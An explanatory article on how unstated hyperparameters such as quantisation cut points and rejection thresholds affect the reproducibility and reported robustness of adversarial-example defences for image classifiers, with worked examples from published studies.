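# Unspecified hyperparameters in adversarial defence papers: quantisation thresholds, rejection thresholds and reproducibility

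## What must a defence paper state before others can rebuild it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-studied case, the model is an image classifier and the change is too faint for a person to notice. A defence is a change to the model, its training or its inputs meant to resist such examples. Nearly every defence has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by its designers rather than learned in training, such as the number of brightness levels an image may keep or the score at which the system rejects an input. Defence papers sometimes omit these settings, so anyone who wants to check, compare or attack the defence has to guess them.

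*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance and that the classifier mislabels. The perturbation budget (ε) is the largest distance an attacker may use. Image papers often measure distance as the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.031 lets the attacker shift every pixel by about 8 of its 256 brightness levels.

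Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.89% clean accuracy for the undefended vision model DINOv2, but 0% robust accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 3/255. PGD is a standard attack that takes many small steps in the direction that raises the model's error, pulling the image back inside the budget after each step.

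Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and NIST classifies it as white-box.

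### Defences that quantise and defences that reject

Quantisation divides a continuous range into bins and replaces every value in a bin with a single value. A perturbation too small to move a pixel into another bin therefore leaves that pixel's quantised value unchanged. The designer must choose the number of bins and the cut points between them. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used the simplest version on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with one cut at 0.5 that turns every pixel into 0 or 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.30 then has no effect on pixels that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. Other designs keep more levels. Thermometer encoding, for example, writes each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Belousov and colleagues allow K levels per colour channel and pass each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, a printing technique called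 dithering.

A rejecting defence leaves the classifier unchanged and computes a score for each input. If the score passes a threshold, the system refuses the input or flags it as adversarial. Xu and colleagues also built a defence of this kind on top of their quantiser. They run the classifier on the original image and on a "squeezed" copy, then add up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities, which gives a score between 0 and 2. Ordinary images cluster near 0 because squeezing hardly alters the classifier's output, and adversarial examples cluster near 2.

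Any threshold will misclassify some images. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that the defence rejects, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. An operating point is one threshold setting together with the two rates it produces. Lowering the threshold on Xu and colleagues' score rejects more adversarial examples but also more unaltered inputs, so readers can learn very little from a detection rate reported without its false positive rate.

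*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) gives most of the details needed to rebuild its detector for vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text. The score is the number of attack-related internal features that an image activates, averaged over the pieces into which the model divides the image. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of held-out clean images, where α is the target false positive rate. The paper uses 100 held-out images per dataset and sets α to 2%, so only 2% of those images score above the threshold. Another team could repeat this procedure on another model. They could also see that, with 100 images, the two or three highest scores determine the threshold, so the false positive rate on new images may well differ from 2%.

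### Running the authors' code and rebuilding from the paper

Checking a published result can mean different things. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examines machine-learning papers from the leading computer security conferences, using definitions from the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproducibility means that an independent team obtains consistent results with the same data, code and computing environment. Replicability means that a study asking the same question obtains consistent results with its own data. The National Academies also define generalizability, the extent to which a result holds in other contexts or populations.

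Rebuilding a defence from its description, which is more plainly called re-implementation, does not fit neatly under either reproducibility or replicability. The test images are usually the same public ones, as in reproduction, but the code is new. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) place it near replicability in their terminology review, *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, and report that the researcher Edward Raff calls such a result "independently reproducible".

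A defence paper must state its thresholds if others are to re-implement the defence from the text alone. Anyone who runs the original code gets the thresholds with it, even if the paper omits them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that an eight-page conference paper can rarely hold every detail, and treat the source code as the definitive reference for the algorithm. They also report that in the 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

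Still, code is only a partial remedy. Many papers come without any (about 60% of those that Olszewski and colleagues examined), and rerunning the original code repeats any mistakes in it. A successful rerun also does not show whether the result depends on one lucky setting. To test that, someone has to change the setting, and they need to know what the authors chose and why.

### Four kinds of gap

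The most obvious gap is a missing value. Suppose a paper reports that its detector catches 95% of attacks by rejecting every image that scores above a threshold t, but doesn't give the value of t. A second team can search for a t that also catches 95%, but that t might reject 3% of ordinary images or 30%. If the paper doesn't report its false positive rate either, the team has nothing to compare its own rate with.

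A paper can also report a value without the rule used to choose it. Suppose the invented paper gives only "t = 0.37". That value suits the original trained model, but a rebuilt model that started training from different random weights may have a different distribution of scores, in which case 0.37 would give a different operating point. Readers also cannot tell whether 0.37 came from clean images, as in the quantile rule above, or whether the authors tried many values and picked the one that caught the most attacks in the reported test. The second procedure would make the defence look better than it is. The papers that Olszewski and colleagues present as the best examples list all hyperparameters in a table and explain how they were chosen, for instance by grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list.

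A defence paper must also define every symbol in its formulas. Suppose a paper writes a score as d + γs and explains that d is a distance and s a measure of smoothness, but does not mention γ. It could be a constant, something the model learns, or a quantity that differs from image to image. Someone rebuilding the defence would not know which to look for, whereas with a missing threshold they would at least know what was missing. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, found that β was undefined in the paper on AmI, a detector from 2018.

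Finally, a paper may give the value for one dataset only. A hypothetical paper might test a quantising defence on handwritten digits, road signs and chest X-rays, but list the cut points (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) only for the digits. Those cut points may not suit the X-rays, because settings can differ greatly between datasets. Using the same squeezer, a filter that smooths each 2×2 patch of pixels, Xu and colleagues set a rejection threshold of 0.0029 on the digits and 1.1296, nearly 400 times as high, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which describes a detector for medical scans, recommends choosing the threshold for each model and problem, depending on whether false alarms or missed attacks matter more.

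Released code supplies values missing from the paper and usually shows what an undefined symbol does. However, it may not include the search used to choose those values, and it may include settings for only one of the datasets.

A paper on a quantising defence must state at least the number of levels, the cut points, and whether the classifier was trained on quantised images. A paper on a rejecting defence must give the exact formula for the score, the threshold, the images used to set it, and the rates at which that threshold rejects clean and adversarial images. Both kinds of paper must explain each choice and give separate values for each dataset and model.

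### Why a guessed setting matters more in security

Olszewski and colleagues point out that changing any hyperparameter alters the underlying algorithm. This is true throughout machine learning, but it matters more in security because the quantity of interest is a worst case. Carlini and colleagues write one common measure of robustness as the average, over test inputs x with true labels y, of the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over every x′ within the budget ε. Here L is a loss that grows with the model's error, and f is the whole defended model, including its settings. Changing a cut point or threshold therefore changes f, and a different x′ may then be the most damaging.

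Ordinary testing is poor at finding rare failures because it doesn't search for them as an attacker would. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

A paper that defends with 1-bit quantisation must state its cut point, because the cut determines which pixels an attacker can flip. With the cut at 0.5 and a budget of 0.30, the attacker can flip only pixels that start between 0.20 and 0.80. MNIST's black background has values at or near 0, so the attacker can flip almost none of it. If a second team finds no cut point in the paper and picks 0.25, the attacker can turn any background pixel white by raising it from 0 to 0.30. Both teams would describe their defence as "1-bit quantisation". *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026), which studies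 a family of classifiers that work only with binary inputs, likewise notes that quantisation may make a model more stable under some perturbations but more vulnerable to others that push values across a threshold.

How much a setting matters can vary widely within one paper. When Belousov and colleagues dithered images to K = 3 levels, accuracy was 87.81% under a PGD attack that took no account of the dithering. At K = 20 it fell to 7.86%, although clean accuracy rose from 91.74% to 94.89%. With a blur added after the dithering, accuracy under PGD stayed between 88.3% and 89.6% for K between 2 and 20, but it still varied by about ten percentage points under a stronger attack designed to survive image processing. If a paper omitted K, its readers could not tell which of these situations applied.

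Results for a defence that rejects inputs also depend on its threshold. A successful attack needs an image that the model misclassifies and the detector accepts. A rebuilt detector with a looser threshold than the original accepts more misclassified images, which can make the defence look weaker than the one originally tested, while a stricter threshold can make it look stronger.

Athalye and colleagues hold that a defence claim is testable only if the defence is completely specified, "with all hyperparameters given". They define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, and the attack must account for any later modification. A re-implementation with a guessed threshold is in effect a modified defence. If an attack breaks it, the original designers can reply that the setting was wrong, and if it survives, that is only weak evidence for the original. An all-purpose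 attack would not solve this problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all thirteen published defences they chose, although nearly all had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers. They found that no single strategy would have worked on every defence. They had the source code for all thirteen, either public or on request.

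A fixed rejection threshold is a poor secret for a designer to withhold deliberately. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker with query access cannot extract it. Replacing the threshold changes the false positive rate, which ordinary users will notice. An attacker who knows the rest of the system and can craft images with chosen scores can find the threshold by submitting them and seeing which are rejected. On a scale from 0 to 2, ten queries that each halve the interval locate the threshold to within about 0.002.

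## How do the number and placement of quantisation bins change the reported result?

### One cut point on a black-and-white image

If every pixel in an image is pure black (0) or pure white (1), an attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white pixel to at least 0.7. If a quantiser's only cut point lies between those two values, no permitted change moves a pixel across it, and the classifier receives exactly the original image. A cut at 0.25, the second team's choice in the earlier example, lets the attacker turn black pixels white but not white pixels black, so the attacker can draw new strokes anywhere but cannot erase any. A cut at 0.75 has the opposite effect. For a budget of ε, the safe interval for the cut runs from ε to 1 − ε, so it narrows as the budget grows and disappears at 0.5.

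MNIST's handwritten digits come close to this ideal. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of their pixels are near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. On those figures, an attacker can push about 59 of the 784 pixels in an average image across a threshold at 0.5, but nearly 690 across a threshold at 0.25.

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) reported a similar count of about 47 pixels that an attacker could push into the other bin in the median MNIST image. When they attacked the whole system with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy was 0% without quantisation and 75.39% with two bins, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.76%. The few grey pixels were still enough to cause errors on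 nearly a quarter of the images.

Some networks learn such thresholds without anyone specifying them. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model to classify them correctly. In the MNIST networks that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trained this way, only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters contributed to the output, and they acted as thresholds. No permitted change to a pixel darker than β − ε affects a filter with threshold β. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes this defence, the leading one at the time, as not much better than simple binarisation.

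High robust accuracy on binarised digits can also hide errors on images whose true label has changed. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows altered digits that people read as a different number but that become identical to the original after binarisation. The model therefore still predicts the original label with high confidence. Robust accuracy counts this prediction as correct, on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the true label.

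### Encoding one pixel by hand

Thermometer encoding uses many cut points and records which side of each one a pixel falls on. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Thermometer Encoding* as a defence against adversarial examples. They wanted to break networks' nearly linear response to their inputs, which lets tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the output. Plain quantisation gives the network one rounded number per pixel, but each bit of a thermometer code has its own weights, so the network's response can change sharply between one brightness level and the next.

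The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* describes the full method. The designer chooses k cut points, 0 < b₁ < b₂ < … < b_k = 1, "in some fashion", and the paper states that it uses k equal bins, with bᵢ = i/k. The encoder finds the bin that contains the pixel and sets that bin's bit and every later bit to 1.

With ten levels, the cuts lie at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A pixel of 0.66 falls in bin 7, between 0.6 and 0.7, so its code is 0000001111. A pixel of 0.71 falls in bin 8 and becomes 0000000111, which differs by one bit. A much darker pixel of 0.13 becomes 0111111111, which differs from the first code by five bits. The number of differing bits therefore increases with the difference in brightness. The paper also tests one-hot encoding, which sets only the bit for the pixel's own bin, so any two different bins are equally far apart.

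The printed formula for finding the bin contains a mistake. It defines the bin of a pixel θ as the "largest index" α for which θ ≤ b_α. Since b_k = 1 and no pixel exceeds 1, the largest such index is always k, so the formula would encode every pixel as 0000000001 and erase the image. The examples in the paper's table, including the code for 0.66, imply that the formula should use the smallest index.

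Anyone who implemented the formula as printed would notice the error at once, because the classifier could learn nothing. A wrong guess about the cut points would be harder to notice, because the model would still train normally and reach a plausible robust accuracy, though a different one from the original.

The stated number of levels can also mean different things. The last bit of Buckman and colleagues' thermometer code is always 1, so k levels give only k − 1 inner cuts that have any effect. *CRISP* (2026), which describes an interpretable classifier with binary inputs, also notes that one bit of its thermometer code never changes. Chen and colleagues round each pixel to the nearest of k evenly spaced values, which makes the first and last bins half as wide as the others. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* counts thresholds instead of levels. The table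 shows where the cuts fall in each scheme when the stated number is 4.

| Source | What the 4 counts | Inner cut points |
|---|---|---|
| *Thermometer Encoding* | levels | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 |
| *CRISP* | bits, one of them constant | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 |
| Chen and colleagues | rounded values | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 |
| *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* | thresholds | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 |

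An attacker with a budget of 0.18 could push a black pixel over the first threshold in Chen and colleagues' scheme, but not in any of the other schemes. If a paper described its quantisation only as "evenly spaced, 4", readers could not tell which of these schemes it used.

### The sweep over the number of levels

Buckman and colleagues report in their abstract that thermometer encoding raised the best white-box robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%. The 79.16% figure comes from an adversarially trained model with 16 levels, attacked with a budget of 0.031. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* uses 16 levels by default without giving a reason, but it tests other numbers of levels in its appendix.

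The white-box attack was logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which the team designed for discrete codes and also used in training. For the black-box tests, they made adversarial examples against a separate network without the encoding and tested the defended model on them. In the black-box column below, the separate network had been adversarially trained.

| Levels | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | MNIST, white-box |
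|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.47% | 61.88% | 72.96% | 92.62% |
| 8 | 85.17% | 67.23% | 71.11% | 93.45% |
| 16 | 89.88% | 79.16% | 67.96% | 93.88% |
| 32 | 90.30% | 72.91% | 59.32% | 94.14% |
| 64 | 89.95% | 69.37% | 51.82% | 94.62% |

The headline figure is the highest value in the white-box column. Every setting improves on the earlier 50.00%, by amounts ranging from about 12 to 29 percentage points. A second team that knew only the method's name and chose 8 or 64 levels would have measured 67% to 69%, and might have concluded that the original result did not replicate.

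Buckman and colleagues write that fewer levels gave lower clean accuracy but greater robustness, probably because a given change is less likely to move a value out of its bin when the bins are larger. The black-box column fits that description, with accuracy falling at every step from 4 levels to 64. The white-box column doesn't, because robust accuracy rises by 17 points between 4 and 16 levels and then falls by 10.

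The two columns also give different accuracies for the headline setting. A white-box attacker can use any image that a black-box attacker can, so the model's true robust accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two figures. For 16 levels, that is 67.96%, not 79.16%. Using the lower figure in each row, 16 levels is still the best setting, but it leads 8 levels by less than one point. At 64 levels, the gain over 50.00% shrinks to less than two points.

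On MNIST, white-box accuracy rises with the number of levels, but by only two points over the whole sweep. The two sweeps are not strictly comparable because the team trained the CIFAR-10 models on adversarial examples alone and the MNIST models on a mixture of clean and adversarial ones.

### How much of the brightness range lies near a cut

An attacker can change a pixel's level only if the pixel lies within ε of an inner cut. Each of the k − 1 inner cuts has a band of width 2ε around it. As long as the bands don't overlap, they cover a share of (k − 1) · 2ε of the brightness range. With ε = 0.031, this gives:

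- 3 × 0.062 = 18.6% for 4 levels
- 7 × 0.062 = 43.4% for 8 levels
- 15 × 0.062 = 93.0% for 16 levels.

At 32 levels, the bands overlap and cover almost all possible brightness values. The share of pixels they cover in a real photograph can differ, because pixels cluster at some values more than others.

White-box accuracy was higher with 16 levels than with 4, but 4 levels should have done far better if the defence worked mainly by absorbing small changes inside bins. At 16 levels, nearly all the brightness values that an attack cannot push into another bin lie close to pure black or pure white. Something else must therefore explain the 79.16%, either the bit-by-bit encoding itself or a weakness in the attack. This fits the paper's results for plain quantisation, which made little difference on its own. An adversarially trained model scored 42.09% with 16 quantised levels, against 41.78%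 for one without quantisation.

The same arithmetic explains much of why the MNIST sweep was flat. The perturbation budget is 0.3, and the first of k equal bins ends at 1/k. With two or three levels, the first cut would be at 0.5 or 0.33, too high for an attacker to push a black pixel across. With four levels it is at 0.25, so an attacker can alter the entire black background. The sweep started at four levels, so it compared only settings in which the background was vulnerable.

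*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* studies classifiers that look up stored bit patterns instead of multiplying inputs by weights. Of the MNIST test pixels they receive, 81% are exactly 0. With one, two or four evenly spaced thresholds, an attacker with a budget of 0.15 can change the code of 2.9%, 6.1% or 10.3% of pixels. With six thresholds the share rises to 100%, because the first threshold is at 1/7 (about 0.143), close enough for the attacker to push pixels at 0 across it.

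The attacks in that study became more effective as the number of thresholds grew. One of them, simulated annealing, moves randomly chosen pixels just across a neighbouring threshold and tends to keep the moves that hurt the classifier. It has a different budget, which limits the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Its success rate rose from 62.0% with one threshold to 75.5% with two, 90.0% with four and 95.0% with six. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%, so a researcher who guessed the wrong number of thresholds could match the published clean accuracy without noticing the mistake.

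### Moving the cuts without changing their number

In one experiment, Buckman and colleagues placed the cuts at percentiles of the pixel values in each colour channel instead of using bins of equal width. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* describes this in two sentences, which report no significant difference in accuracy or robustness on MNIST but give no figures.

MNIST is a poor dataset for testing percentile cuts because four fifths of its pixels are exactly 0, so at least 12 of the 15 inner cuts for a 16-level code would fall on 0. The paper requires all cut points to be distinct and greater than 0, so the experiment must have needed a rule for ties, which the paper does not state. The attacker could also already reach every black pixel under equal spacing. The experiment does not show what effect percentile cuts would have on CIFAR-10, where the number of levels mattered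 much more.

Chen and colleagues later tested placement on several datasets, using plain quantisation rather than thermometer codes. One of their methods takes the most common pixel value as the first code, removes all pixels within a chosen distance of it, and repeats. Another, k-medoids, looks for the set of codes with the smallest total distance to the pixels in the training images. The quantiser then replaces each pixel with its nearest code.

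Bin placement changed the result on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. An adversarially trained classifier without quantisation had 71.53% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Quantising to two evenly spaced values lowered this to 66.52%, while using two values chosen by k-medoids raised it to 73.63%. A paper that specified only "two bins" could therefore report that quantisation helps or that it hurts, depending on where the bins were placed.

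On CIFAR-10, choosing the bins to fit the data hardly helped. Adversarially trained classifiers scored 47.11% with 16 evenly spaced levels per colour channel, 46.90% with 300 colours chosen by frequency, 46.68% with 300 chosen by k-medoids, and 45.50% with no quantisation. Chen and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's colours not forming separate clusters. They estimate that an attacker can produce about 300²⁷⁶ different quantised versions of the median CIFAR-10 image, compared with 2⁴⁷ for the median MNIST image.

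Exact codes also make it possible to prove that some images are safe. For each pixel, Chen and colleagues list the codes that an attacker could reach, then run the classifier on every combination. If the classification never changes, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. They proved this for 96.43% of MNIST test images at a budget of 0.1, but only 4.31% at 0.3, because nearly all the other images had too many combinations to check. A reader who doesn't know the codes cannot repeat the proof, and a proof for one set of codes does not carry over to another.

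The largest effect of placement appears in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*. The paper changes only the spacing of the thresholds in BTHOWeN, a classifier with six thresholds per pixel. The original design fits a bell curve to each pixel's values in the training images and crowds the thresholds around the average. Clean accuracy was 95.20% with this design and 94.16% with even spacing. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at every pixel reduced accuracy to 10.12% with the original design, the level of random guessing among ten digits, but left it at 94.33% with even spacing.

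The collapse happens because the thresholds are so close together. If a pixel has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, four such thresholds all fall between 0.758 and 0.842, so a change from 0.75 to 0.85 flips all four bits, from 0000 to 1111. The random noise flipped an average of 613 of each image's 4,704 bits with the original thresholds and 52 with evenly spaced ones. A neural network with adversarial training might cope better than this classifier, which had none. The original thresholds gave higher clean accuracy, so choosing between the two schemes on that measure would have favoured the one more sensitive to noise.

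### A complete specification and a false claim

Athalye and colleagues rebuilt Buckman and colleagues' thermometer defence and attacked it again. They probably relied largely on the paper, because the defence's code is not among the four complete releases they list. They reproduced the paper's result, measuring 80% robust accuracy under LS-PGA at a budget of 0.031. The published settings were evidently enough for this, even with a wrong formula.

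They then used a stronger attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A thermometer code changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives an ordinary gradient-based attack no direction to follow. BPDA runs the real encoder when computing the model's output, but when it works backwards to decide how to change each pixel, it replaces every step with a ramp that starts at the corresponding cut point. The attack therefore directly uses the published cut points.

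BPDA reduced robust accuracy from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against LS-PGA, which was too weak to prepare the model for a better attack. Without adversarial training, the encoded model's accuracy fell from 50% under LS-PGA to 0% under BPDA. They also point out that the white-box attack in the original results did less damage than the black-box attack, a sign that it was probably not working properly.

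Their own description swaps the ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, which carries the same information. It also contains a small error of its own. They write that rounding the ramp down gives the code, but the ramp never reaches 1, so rounding down always gives 0. Rounding up gives the intended result. The experiments in both papers evidently ran on correct code.

Buckman and colleagues stated the number of levels, the spacing, the training method and the attack settings. Their main claim was still wrong, but these details let others test it.

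Athalye and colleagues did not repeat the sweep, so their results don't show whether 16 levels is still the best choice under BPDA. Chen and colleagues also used BPDA, and their CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that the peak at 16 levels may have come from the weaker attack. With plain quantisation and adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 34.30% with 2 bins to 46.80% with 8, then barely changed, at 47.11% with 16 and 47.20% with 32.

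For classifiers without adversarial training, Chen and colleagues found that fewer bins gave higher accuracy under attack, though at a much smaller attack budget of 2 brightness levels out of 256. Robust accuracy fell from 18.05% with 2 bins to 4.51% with 32. The two-bin model's clean accuracy was only 38.30%, which made it hardly usable. Retraining it on quantised images raised clean accuracy to 80.38% and robust accuracy to 46.44%. The best number of bins therefore depends on the classifier's training and the attack used to compare settings, so a paper needs to report both.

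### Cut points learned in training

Designers can also leave the placement to the training process. Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *QuSecNets*, put a quantisation layer in front of an image classifier and compared fixed, evenly spaced cuts with learned ones. For n levels, the layer turns a pixel x into

y = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−z(x − t_k))),

where the sum runs over the n − 1 cut points t_k. Each term is a smooth step from 0 to 1 centred on one cut, and z sets its steepness. Because the steps are smooth, training can adjust each cut by gradient descent along with the network's weights. The team tested between 2 and 6 levels.

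They set z to 50 for fixed cuts and to 5 for learned ones. With one cut at 0.5 and z = 50, the layer turns a black pixel into almost 0, even after an attacker raises the pixel to 0.3. With z = 5, the output is 0.08 for the black pixel and 0.27 for the raised one, so the layer shrinks the attacker's change but does not remove it. Near the cut, the layer with z = 5 enlarges small changes by about a quarter.

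Khalid and colleagues report that learned cuts usually did better on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Since the two versions also differ in steepness, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning the cuts. A single-step attack is also a weak test, as the failure of thermometer encoding under BPDA shows.

The paper names the network and gives both values of z, but it does not list the learning rate, the starting cuts or the final ones. The number of cuts the model learned is also unclear. The text describes a separate quantisation function for each pixel, but the symbol t_k has no pixel index. A two-level MNIST model could therefore have 1 learned cut or 784.

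The printed derivative is also a problem because it adds up the slopes of all the steps, although moving one cut affects only its own step. Taken literally, it gives every cut the same update, so the spacing between cuts would never change.

Readers need the values of learned cuts, even though these are no longer strictly hyperparameters. A paper should list the final cuts or release the trained model, and say whether all pixels share the same cuts. It must also give the steepness, the starting cuts and the learning rate so that others can repeat the training. Training several times from different random weights would show whether the cuts converge to the same values. If they don't, the paper should report robust accuracy for each run, because one list of cuts would describe only one of the possible defences.

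## How does the rejection threshold change what a defence appears to achieve?

### One detector, many detection rates

Moving a rejection threshold changes the false positive rate and the detection rate together. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for clean images and mean 2 for adversarial examples, and it rejects every image that scores above a threshold t. The false positive rate is then 1 − Φ(t) and the detection rate is 1 − Φ(t − 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A false positive rate of 5% requires t = 1.64, and the detector then catches 1 − Φ(−0.36), or 64%, of adversarial examples.

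| False positive rate | Threshold t | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.00 | 98% |

All five rows describe the same detector. Two papers could correctly report 37% and 76% for it on the same images.

A high detection rate can also be of little use when attacks are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are adversarial, the detector in the 5% row catches 64 of them and rejects 4,995 clean inputs, so about one in 80 rejected inputs is adversarial.

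Copying a threshold without the rule used to choose it can change a defence's measured performance. In the same example, suppose a rebuilt model gives every image a score 0.3 higher than the original did. Copying t = 1.64 would then produce a false positive rate of 9% and a detection rate of 74%. Choosing a new t that only 5% of clean images exceed would restore the original detection rate of 64%.

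### Choosing the squeezers as well as the threshold

Xu and colleagues' feature-squeezing detector compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified, or "squeezed", copies. One squeezer reduces bit depth. To keep i bits, it multiplies each pixel by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With 2 bits, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 1.2, rounds to 1 and ends up as 0.33.

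Another squeezer, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. A 2×2 window holds four pixels, so it has two middle values, and the implementation takes the greater one. Software that averages the two would produce a slightly different squeezer. A third squeezer, non-local means, searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around the pixel and averages them. Its three settings are the size of the search area, the size of the patch and the strength of the filter.

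The joint detector runs several squeezers and keeps the largest of their scores. To set its threshold, Xu and colleagues generated 100 adversarial examples with each attack, added an equal number of clean images and split the set randomly in half. On one half, they chose a threshold that at most 5% of the clean images exceeded, and they tested the detector on the other half. They limited false alarms rather than maximising overall accuracy because most real inputs are harmless, and a detector with many false alarms would be useless.

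On the second half, the false positive rate was 3.98% for MNIST, 4.93% for CIFAR-10 and 8.33% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet rate is well above the target. Each half contained only about 450 clean ImageNet images, so roughly the 22 highest scores determined the threshold.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold without using the attacks, but they did use them to choose the squeezers. They tried several combinations on each dataset and kept the one that detected best across all the attacks. The detection rates they highlight, 98.15% on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet, come from this comparison. The resulting bias is probably small on CIFAR-10, because the chosen combination of three squeezers beat 2×2 median smoothing alone by only about one percentage point.

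Someone reimplementing the defence who guessed the squeezer would do much worse. Under the same 5% rule, single squeezers on CIFAR-10 detected between 1.3% and 83.6% of successful attacks. The worst was 1-bit depth reduction, which also changes the classifier's output on ordinary photographs. Its threshold was 1.9997 on a scale that ends at 2, so adversarial examples had almost no room to score higher.

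The 84.53% detection rate also depends on the mix of attacks. It covers eleven attacks, and the rates for individual attacks ranged from 20.8% for the fast gradient sign method to 100% for four others.

Xu and colleagues also compared their detector with MagNet, which passes images through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct them. They adjusted their threshold until their detector's false positive rate matched MagNet's.

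| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing detects | MagNet detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.98% | 98.15% | not tested |
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93% | 84.53% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

Under the stricter requirement, feature squeezing scored 19 percentage points lower on MNIST and 23 lower on CIFAR-10. If each detector had kept its own threshold, feature squeezing would have appeared slightly better than MagNet on MNIST (98% against 96%), but at equal false positive rates it was 17 points worse. Scoring rules that fix an error rate in advance avoid this problem.

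These detection rates count only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. Including failed attempts reduces the 78.75% rate to 69.08%, so a paper also needs to specify which examples its detection rate includes.

The threshold also affects how often adaptive attacks succeed. Warren He and colleagues (2017) designed an attack to find images that fool the classifier and score below a chosen threshold. It succeeded every time against an earlier version of feature squeezing with a threshold of 0.3076. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack against their later MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029, and it succeeded 68% of the time. They had also changed the classifier, so the threshold may explain only part of the difference.

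The attack could change pixels by any amount, and its success rate fell to 1% when the change was capped at 0.3 per pixel. However, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks easily got past the joint detector with little visible distortion.

The paper gives everything another team needs to rebuild the detector: the squeezers and their settings, the rule of taking the largest score, the 5% target and the source of the clean images. With these, the team can calculate a threshold for its own model and use the published one only as a rough check.

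### A detector with ninety thresholds

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses a separate threshold for each pair of classes. It argues that adversarial changes are fragile, so adding random noise to an altered image partly undoes the attack and moves the classifier's scores back towards the true class. Adding noise to an ordinary image tends not to move the scores in any consistent direction.

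The test has four steps:

1. The classifier assigns the image x to a class y. For every other class z, the detector computes the log-odds, which is the raw score of z minus the raw score of y.
2. It adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting change in the log-odds.
3. It standardises this average, using the mean and standard deviation of the same change in training images of class y.
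4. It flags the image if the standardised value reaches the threshold τ(y,z) for at least one class z.

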